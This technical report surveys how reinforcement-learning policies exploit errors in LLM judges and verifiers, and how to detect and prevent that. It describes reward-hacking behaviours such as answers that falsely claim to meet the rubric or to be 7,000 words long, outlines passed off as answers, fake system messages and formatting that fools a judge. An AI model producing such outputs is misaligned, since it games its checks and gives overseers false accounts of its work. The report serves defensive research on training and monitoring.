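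The hallucination score sometimes falls for the wrong reason. When five models had to summarise groups of related documents in 100 words, their average scores dropped from about 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. The researchers read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that the judge had mostly treated omitted details as inventions. Adding one false clause to some ordinary summaries would better test whether the judge can detect an invention.

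### Claims of compliance that earned full credit

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) documents a clear case of a false ceiling. It compares two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning with rubrics. In both, a larger teacher model sees the rubric and the small model does not. In the baseline, the teacher is told to maximise the rubric score and writes complete answers, which the small model learns to reproduce. In the paper's own method, on-policy distillation, the small model writes the answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Reinforcement learning follows both, with Qwen3-32B marking each criterion as met or not met.

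After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on RubricHub Science, a set of science questions with weighted criteria, both models scored well. The team searched the answers for wording that mentioned the rubric or made favorable claims about the answer's own correctness, structure or length. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion.

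| | Baseline | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system, when particles must stay a minimum distance apart. The baseline's answer stated that it "is at least 7000 words long", that it covered the full derivation and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it 1.000. The distilled model wrote out formulas for the distribution and its normalising sum, and got 0.648. A word count would have exposed the baseline's claim about length, which was impossible because the judge's context was limited to 8,192 tokens, too few for 7,000 words of English and the rubric.

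In 41.2% of the baseline's groups at this stage, all eight answers got full credit. If all of those answers had deserved it, the regraded average would have been at least 0.412, even if every other answer had scored zero. The actual average was 0.404, so at least some of them didn't deserve full credit. This was probably true in most of these groups, since some answers in the other groups must also have kept some credit.

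The two regraded scores aren't fully comparable. The stricter prompt applied only to flagged answers, so it could hardly affect the distilled model's score, even if that model's other answers had defects. The team also had GPT-4o-mini grade every answer on a held-out set, with a similar warning about empty claims, and the gap between the methods was much smaller. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the baseline scored 0.682 and distillation scored 0.735. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.815 and 0.829. These results come from a different judge and possibly different stages of training, so they don't refute the regrading, but they do show that 0.404 is a poor estimate of the baseline's general quality.

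Wang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's answers contained some claims of compliance alongside real content, and that reinforcement learning amplified the claims once the judge rewarded them. In another run, they asked the teacher for complete answers without telling it to maximise the score. This time the baseline learned to write outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, but did neither. The judge gave this response 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading these lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362.

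### How a ceiling affects training

If all eight answers to a question are empty claims and the judge gives each one 1.0, every advantage is zero, as in any group with equal rewards. The rubric reward no longer encourages the claims, but it doesn't discourage them either.

If the real derivation, which scores 0.648, replaces one of the claims, the mean is (7 × 1 + 0.648) / 8 = 0.956 and the population standard deviation is about 0.116. Each remaining claim has an advantage of (1 − 0.956) / 0.116 ≈ +0.38, while the derivation has (0.648 − 0.956) / 0.116 ≈ −2.65. Training therefore makes the only answer with any content less likely. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the judge scored the claims 0.

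| Group | Advantage of each claim | Advantage of the derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight claims at 1.0 | 0 | |
| Seven claims at 1.0, derivation at 0.648 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Seven claims at 0, derivation at 0.648 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

The size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect the advantage, just as the size of a length penalty doesn't when the judge accepts every answer. If the derivation scored 0.99, its advantage would still be −2.65. A trivial difference in score can therefore push a policy near a false ceiling strongly away from good answers. These figures apply to standard GRPO, whereas Wang and colleagues used a variant with a different normalisation. The mixed group is an invented example that combines scores from two of their models.

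The example also shows why spread alone is a poor goal. The group with the derivation has more spread than the group of eight claims, but training on it reinforces the wrong behavior.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on whether the judge is crediting things that aren't there or the criteria are too coarse. In the first case, the judge should be required to cite evidence. In the regrading by Wang and colleagues, the new prompt lowered the baseline's average from 0.830 to 0.422. A program then removed credit where the quoted text was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer, which lowered the average to 0.404. Most of the drop therefore came from the new prompt. The prompt both ruled out credit for claims and required quotations, so we can't tell which mattered more. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the stricter judge during training, the same gap that Gupta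 and Joshi noted for Master-RM.

Finer criteria help in the second case. When every answer satisfies a criterion, *RuACT* has a model propose narrower ones and keeps up to three that some answers meet and others don't. The original criterion keeps half its weight, and the new ones split the other half. On medical questions, this raised the reward's agreement with an independent LLM judge from 57.7% to 60.8%. A control that shuffled the narrower criteria also gave more answers different rewards, but lowered agreement to 53.6%.

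The gain in agreement is small, and finer criteria may not help against empty claims, because a judge that accepts "the derivation is complete" for one broad criterion may also accept it for three narrow ones. *RuACT* used Qwen3-32B as its judge in training, the same model that gave full credit to the 7,000-word claim.

Rewards from before and after a rubric change are not comparable. In one example from *HarnessRL* (2026), the average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8 after changes to the rubric, while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0.

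Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the effort should go into separating the best answers from one another. Their reasoning starts from the policy that best trades off reward against staying close to the original model:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the original model. The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the influence. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, the top-scoring tenth of the original model's answers make up about 40% of the new policy's output, and the bottom half make up about 8%. An error near the top of the scale therefore does far more damage than one near the bottom. The proof assumes that the judge's scores are spread evenly, which rules out ties, so it supports focusing on top answers but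 doesn't cover a saturated judge.

To build such rubrics, GPT-4.1 first writes criteria from the prompt alone. It then compares two strong answers and adds or refines criteria to reflect the differences between them. In the repeated version, it does this with the two answers that score highest under the current rubric. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them mentioned.

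The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubrics. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to health questions over those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. It also shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on which answer was better when one came from Qwen3-8B and the other from the untrained model, with ties counted as wrong.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Health win rate | Agreement, stronger model's answers | Agreement, untrained model's answers |
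|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a better model | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from the better model | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining the rubrics helped mostly with pairs of better answers, as intended. But even the best rubric ranked fewer than half of these pairs correctly, and the rubric with the highest win rate was not the most accurate on them, so accuracy on these pairs doesn't explain the whole improvement. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, offers a more independent check, and scores there rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

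Pairwise comparison avoids the top of the scale. Landesberg found that GPT-5 tied 59.8% of 7,000 answer pairs when it scored the answers separately and 3.9% when it compared them directly. When the separate scores tied but the reference favored one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. The judge could evidently detect differences that were missing from its scores. But comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test, where the judge compared all pairs among four answers and token use counted.

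In training, comparing every pair of eight answers in both orders would take 56 judgments, instead of the eight needed to score each answer once. If all eight are empty claims, some will still win, and the policy will learn to write the claims that win most often.

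## Predicting which judge errors reinforcement learning will exploit

Before training a policy, someone needs to know which of the judge errors found by these tests matter. The error with the highest false-positive rate isn't always the most dangerous, because training reinforces a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. A judge may accept a lone "{" on most problems, but a policy that never writes "{" won't be rewarded for it. A pattern that the judge accepts only 30% of the time can still earn many rewards if the policy writes it often.

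Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates in the exposure score introduced earlier:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of answers in a training step, p is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The result is the number of rewards the pattern can expect to earn per step at the start of training. For two invented patterns and 256 answers per step, the scores are:

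| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Share the judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 85% | 0.65 |
| B | 4% | 30% | 3.07 |

The policy should exploit B first because B earns almost five times as many rewards per step as A, even though A would look like the bigger problem in a test of the judge alone.

### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 patterns, including lone symbols, random characters, bare claims that the answer is correct and fake system messages. They first measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, followed one of the patterns, so every exposure was below 0.03.

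The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. This separated how often the policy wrote a pattern from how often the judges accepted it. The researchers then sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of problems and recorded the exposure scores before reinforcement learning began.

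The researchers did 36 main runs of 300 GRPO steps each. They paired each of four judges with three versions of the policy on both hard and easy problems (24 runs), and tested three more judges on hard problems only (9 runs). In the remaining 3 runs, the policy had no planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that followed it and that the judge accepted rose, as a share of all test answers, by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

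The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The table shows how often each score was highest for the pattern the policy exploited first. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, measured on the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Score | First exploit ranked highest | Exploited pattern scores higher |
|---|---|---|
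| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Share of the policy's answers alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest share of the policy's answers. The false-positive rate alone still does well in the last column, probably because it rules out the many patterns a judge never accepts, but it is much worse at choosing among the rest. Ranking the judges from least to most accurate on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance (37.9%).

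These results also help explain the earlier finding that a policy exploited a verifier after Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned it to be more accurate. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the original and fine-tuned versions of that verifier. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run in which the original's highest exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest value at which the policy exploited anything in the main runs.

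All 12 predictions were correct, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the runs started from only three versions of the policy. The researchers therefore added six runs, each from its own starting policy, with only two planted patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure and one of its two factors, false-positive rate or frequency, gave different predictions. In four runs, the pattern with the lower false-positive rate had higher exposure because the policy wrote it 3.6 to 5.6 times as often. In the other two, the rarer pattern had higher exposure because the judge accepted it three times as often. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

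Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the first exploit. The fitted formula predicted that exploitation would begin at about step 89 for pattern B and about step 440 for pattern A, after these runs had ended. All six additional runs fell within the predicted ranges, but exploitation began after only 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps, so the formula may predict exploitation too late.

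### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first exploit has changed that policy. In three of the four runs where the pattern exploited first had the lower false-positive rate, the other planted pattern later replaced it. The second exploit began 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, although its initial exposure in those runs was only 0.89 to 1.46.

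This happens because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. In one of these runs, the judge accepted the first pattern 61% of the time and the second 90%. Early on, most answers were failed attempts at the problem, so both patterns scored above their groups' averages. Once the first pattern filled most of each group, the average reward moved towards 0.61. The first pattern then had little advantage, while the second still scored above average whenever the policy wrote it. In another run with the same two patterns, the policy had stopped writing the second by that point, and the first remained dominant. A high false-positive rate can therefore matter later in training even if it didn't determine which pattern the policy exploited first.

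Removing one exploit may not help for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern. When they blocked the pattern that had won before, another took its place, and the first exploit appeared only 10 or 20 steps later than it had originally. Exposure predicted the winning pattern in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none.

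The main weakness of this evidence is that the patterns were planted. In the main runs, they replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and without planting, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. All the runs used one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The score also requires a list of patterns, so it can't identify one that nobody has thought to look for.

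### Why hard problems are more dangerous

All the exploits in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often in both sets, so acceptance rates cannot explain the difference, which most likely comes from the size of the advantage.

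Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group. The rewards are ones and zeros, so their mean is q and their sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted answer is then:

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is 1.87 when q is 0.20, a typical value for the hard problems, and 0.69 when q is 0.65, a typical value for the easy ones. Each accepted exploit therefore pushes the policy about 2.7 times as strongly on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

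A rejected answer has an advantage of −√(7q / (8(1 − q))), so the penalty is larger when most of the group succeeds. The table combines the effects of acceptances and rejections for patterns A and B.

| Share accepted in the group | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Average for A (accepted 85%) | Average for B (accepted 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +1.87 | −0.47 | +1.52 | +0.23 |
| 0.65 | +0.69 | −1.27 | +0.39 | −0.69 |

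On easy problems, training makes B less likely despite its exposure of 3.07, because the judge accepts B less often than the policy's other answers. Training makes a pattern more likely on average only if the pattern's false-positive rate is higher than the group's acceptance rate.

Lyu and colleagues put this into a second score, p × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)), which also ranked the first exploited pattern highest in every main run and all six additional ones. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (99.3%), mainly because it gave low scores to patterns on easy problems. For the invented patterns, the score ranks B higher only while the judge accepts less than about 26% of all answers. This fits the one blocked run that exposure got wrong, where the predicted winner had a false-positive rate of 30%, only slightly above the 26% of all answers that the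 judge accepted, and never spread.

Difficulty may not be the only reason the easy problems look safer for training, because the two sets also came partly from different sources. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as some variants of GRPO do, would reduce the difference in advantage without removing it. An accepted answer's advantage would then be 1 − q, or 0.80 on the hard problems and 0.35 on the easy ones.

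### When the policy's ordinary mistakes are enough

A policy's natural output contains wrong solutions more often than odd strings, which are rare. If a judge accepts many ordinary wrong solutions, training will expose that error often from the first step, even if nobody plants odd strings in the output. This is a particular risk for judges that have no reference answer and must assess correctness from the solution alone.

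In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected for the same question. After two rounds, Zhou compared the model's verdicts with the true answers on 1,319 test questions.

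| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65% | 91% |

At the start, about 132 out of every 256 answers would have been wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with about three for pattern B. Training made the wrong answers more convincing but no more common. The change wasn't specific to one judge, since Qwen3-14B, a larger judge not used in training, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average after training, so length bias doesn't explain the result.

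In a control run, Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct ones. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between accuracy and the judge's pass rate did not widen. This shows that the false rewards caused the inflation, rather than the training method.

The 74-point gap between the pass rate and accuracy depends on Zhou's deliberate use of an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning and kept its accuracy near 20%. Only a wrong answer can be a false positive, so the gap can never be larger than the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy on a related test set, the gap after training was under nine points. Even when many answers are wrong, the pass rate does not always become inflated. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, inflation appeared in three of five runs.

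Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same pattern with GRPO. Wang trained two small policies on GSM8K against judges that saw no reference answer, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but no combination gained more than four points of accuracy on average. One accepted solution correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, an error that no list of suspicious strings would catch.

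### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that the same judge could catch most of these mistakes if it wrote down its own answer before comparing it with the one submitted. When it was only told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the submitted solution. It committed to the correct answer 97% of the time, so it could already solve these problems. Zhou concludes that a visible solution draws the judge towards agreeing with it.

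The method also prevented false rewards when used in training. In this version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the submission, and the submission earned a reward only if its answer matched the judge's. Over three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

Having the judge answer the problem before grading helps only if the judge can solve it. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou tested this on programming tasks by having judges choose the best of 16 programs. Answering first reduced the gap between the judge's approval and the true pass rate from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter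 judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The method also needs a final answer that can be matched, which rules out essays and most advice. A program should do the matching where possible. Zhao and colleagues suspected that judges given a reference sometimes compare it with their own solution instead of the submitted one, and a judge that answers first and then does the comparison itself could make the same mistake.

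### Failures with a reference answer

Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues' training run collapsed even though their judge had one. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) also gave their judge a reference in the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments described earlier, and it still averaged 655 false positives per run of 8,000 answers. Repairing the judge cut that average to 42. The policy that produced these answers had only 0.5 billion parameters.

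Runs varied widely around the average of 655, with a standard deviation of 1,286, so a few runs produced most of the errors. With the repaired judge, answers still became very short in 2 of 10 runs. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, solved more problems and exploited the original judge less, producing between 96 and 191 false positives in three runs.

Other runs by the same team show that testing a judge on a fixed list of strings can miss errors that training will exploit. In their tests, General-Verifier, a model trained for judging, accepted at least one string on the list for under 4% of problems. Yet all five training runs that used it to supply the reward collapsed. The policy wrote solutions that stopped before giving an answer, and the verifier filled in the missing answer and accepted it. Policies often produce cut-off solutions because training limits the length of their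 output. A pattern like this can have a high exposure without appearing on any list of attacks, so a test should include unfinished answers sampled from the policy itself.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an unplanned case of judge exploitation in a comparison of four models and four reward mixtures. In 12 of the 16 runs, GPT-4o judged answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and had the correct answer in its prompt. In one run, judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, stayed flat for about 400 steps, then rose from about 5% to about 95% over the next few hundred.

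On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. The answers had gained headings, bullet points and sections of invented context. Running the judge five times gave the same verdict on 95% to 97% of the answers, so repeated judging would not have exposed the errors.

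To test whether formatting caused the errors, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to other models' answers without changing their content. The answers' judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points. This supports formatting as the cause but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4o may have corrected some answers while rewriting them. Checking the rewritten answers against the references would have shown whether it did.

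All 12 runs used the same judge and prompt, but only one policy exploited them. A false-positive rate measured on the judge alone can't explain that difference. Su didn't measure how often each policy used the formatting at the start, so the case is consistent with the exposure explanation but doesn't test it. Su later switched to a much shorter judging prompt and saw no further cases, but doesn't say how many runs this covers. If each run had a 1-in-12 chance of failing, 20 clean runs in a row would still happen about 18% of the time.

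### Why some imperfect judges do little harm

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* seems to conflict with these failures. In it, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, with three unit tests per problem as the reward, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they picked problems at random at a fixed rate and reversed every test result for all the answers to those problems. At rates of up to 20%, the policy finished within one percentage point of a policy trained on correct results. At 30%, it lost about two points. The intervals are wide enough that the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

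Reversing all the rewards in a group is an unusually mild error. It turns every advantage into its opposite, so if it happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20%, the policy still gets 60% of the correct signal on average. Other errors change which answers look better within a group. The table shows the highest score that Qwen3-8B reached with each kind of reward, measured with the true tests.

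| Reward used in training | Best score |
|---|---|
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| 10% of groups reversed | 0.891 |
| 10% of answers reversed | 0.864 |
| 10% of single test results reversed | 0.854 |
| Verdicts from a 30-billion-parameter LLM | 0.871 |
| Verdicts from a 4-billion-parameter LLM | 0.704 |

Every trained version improved on the untrained model's score of 0.487. But with the small LLM as judge, the score peaked early and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising.

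The difference between random and systematic errors could explain why corrupted test results did so little damage. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, so if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often. With a systematic error, the judge may accept one kind of wrong answer more often than correct answers, and the policy then earns more reward by replacing correct answers with wrong ones of that kind.

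The runs with LLM judges fit this account but can't confirm it, because there was only one run with each judge and the two judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their experiments don't cover persistent judge errors. The experiments by Egashira and colleagues described earlier are better evidence that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error.

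### Which errors carry over to new questions

Some persistent errors do little damage beyond the training questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Across 814 runs, they compared scoring by answer keys, LLM judges and artificial judges whose errors they controlled.

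One artificial judge accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen arbitrarily and with nothing in common. It always gave the same verdict on the same answer. After training, the judge accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, so the model had learned which ones the judge accepted. On new questions, the judge accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, no more than chance. The false positives of real judges behaved similarly, with only about 9% of the effect carrying over to new questions.

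Errors that depend on the form of the answer did carry over to new questions. When a judge rewarded long answers, the model also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Errors about a particular kind of question carried over too. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 of the 17 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about former states that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still answered 94% of these questions correctly.

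To check the cause, Yue and Vance kept a judge's other verdicts fixed and changed only those 12. With all 12 accepted, the model refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew. With all 12 rejected, it refused 90%. These rejections are false negatives, and this report is mainly about false positives, but the result shows that as few as 12 verdicts can establish a general habit.

Whether reinforcement learning will exploit a judge error depends both on whether the error is random or systematic and on whether the policy can identify the error's trigger on a new question.

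| Kind of error | Example | Effect on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes at random each time | Test results reversed by chance | Slower or weaker learning |
| Fixed, but specific to one answer | One wrong capital always accepted | Very little |
| Fixed, and tied to a form or kind of question | Headings rewarded, former states rejected | Spreads widely |

The finding in the middle row comes from short factual answers and training that kept the model close to its starting point. Without that constraint, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and accuracy halved in two runs with a lenient judge. The finding is a weak reason to tolerate false positives in a long training run without the constraint.

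### What to log during a run

The most important thing to log is a gold check, an independent measure of correctness that never affects the reward. The judge and the gold check should score the same held-out answers. Plesner and colleagues compared the judge's reward on training problems with true scores on other problems, so differences between the two sets of problems could explain part of the gap they saw.

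The gold check should use the policy's most likely answer to each question, because accuracy on randomly sampled training answers can mislead. In one of Wang's combinations, a policy trained against Qwen2.5-3B seemed to improve from 24% to 39% accuracy on its training samples. On held-out questions, the accuracy of its most likely answers never rose above the initial 33% on average and had fallen to 25% by step 150, while the judge's acceptance rate for those answers rose from 57% to 91%. Checks on saved versions of the policy showed that most of the apparent gain came from random samples converging on the answer the policy already preferred.

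These measures would have caught the failures described above:

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate and gold accuracy on the same held-out answers | Acceptance rises and accuracy doesn't |
| Share of wrong answers that the judge accepts | It rises while the judge stays the same |
| Length, formatting, and share of empty or unfinished answers | A sudden change in any of them |
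| Share of answers that follow each known pattern, and how often the judge accepts them | A pattern spreads and does better than its group |
| Refusals and rejected correct answers, by kind of question | Most of them fall on one kind |

The last row needs a breakdown by kind of question because averages can hide the loss. In Yue and Vance's experiments, overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal while a model gave up most of a category of questions. They also recommend checking for this before training, by having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting the rejections for each kind of question.

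Evaluations should be frequent and continue until training ends. Lyu and colleagues evaluated every 10 steps, and some of the exploits they found took hold by step 40. Su's run looked normal for 400 steps, so a clean early period is weak evidence that the rest of the run will be clean.

Without an answer key, people have to read a sample of accepted answers. If they find no false positives in a sample of 100, the true share is probably below 3%.

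### When to stop

None of these studies tested a rule for stopping, so any threshold is a matter of judgment. A reasonable rule is to pause when the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and gold accuracy is at least 10 percentage points wider than at the start for two evaluations in a row. With 200 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a smaller change could easily be chance. A larger set of questions would justify a lower threshold. A sudden change in length or formatting justifies a pause whatever the size of the gap, because reading 20 answers takes much less time than continuing a bad run.

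The version of the policy to keep is the one with the best gold accuracy, which may come before or after the judge's errors start to grow. In Plesner and colleagues' run with the small judge, the best version came at step 39, and all the later training made the policy worse. Choosing the best of many versions by their scores on one set of questions inflates the chosen version's score on that set, so the final measurement needs questions that weren't used to choose it.

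Once training is paused, someone should read the wrong answers that the judge accepted, repair the judge and recalculate the exposure of every remaining pattern. Training should then restart from a version of the model saved before the exploit spread. The latest version writes the exploit often, so any variant of the exploit that the repaired judge still accepts would start with high exposure.

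## Training against rubrics and against stronger judges

Repairing a judge after every exploit is slow, so a developer might prefer to start with a stronger judge or a more detailed rubric. A stronger judge usually makes fewer errors for the policy to exploit, but some policies learn to write answers that fool strong judges as well as weak ones. A bad answer can also score well on a rubric even when the judge applies it correctly.

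### Where the proxy and gold scores part

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long training against an imperfect reward keeps improving a policy. Human labels were too expensive at this scale, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised policies against each proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold model defines what counts as good in this experiment, so any gap between the two scores is the proxy's error.

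The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the original model's. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the peak is 1.36 at d = 2.7. Reducing β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5. Any β above zero produces a peak, but larger proxies had lower values of β and about the same α, so they allowed more useful training.

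Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, part of every gain in the proxy would be real (half, if the gold score and the noise had equal variance). The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. The decline therefore points to systematic errors or to noise that doesn't fit these assumptions.

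Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original model. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't raise it at any given distance from the original model, so it worked much like stopping training early. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a larger policy as for a smaller one.

The same formula fits training methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline with these methods and may have made it worse. More preference data helped in Gao's experiments, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that those experiments didn't yield an explicit law for dataset size.

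### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same design to LLM judges with rubrics. Criteria with positive weights describe desirable content, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. The reward is:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

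This formula treats all weights as positive. Suppose a medical rubric gives five points for the right drug, three for the dose and two for a warning, and has a two-point penalty for inventing a statistic. An answer with the right drug, the wrong dose, a warning and no invented statistic gets (5 + 2 + 2) / 12 = 0.75. If the judge wrongly credits the dose, the reward is 1. The rubrics in the experiments had only positive weights, so they expressed a ban on inventions as a criterion to meet.

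The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. They did two runs in each field, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its grades were not used as rewards.

Every 25 steps, the team looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these credits that the whole panel rejects:

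exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 16 of those points, the rate is 40%.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
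| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% to 65%, rising | 63% to 75%, rising | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The second row gives false positives as a share of all verdicts, including those on criteria the answer met, although the paper calls these figures false-positive rates. This report defines the FPR as the share of unmet criteria that the judge credits, and that share must be higher.

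The stronger judge clearly reduced exploitation, but the panel still found about a fifth of the policy's newly earned credit to be wrong. Larger policies didn't help. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine under GPT-4o-mini again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

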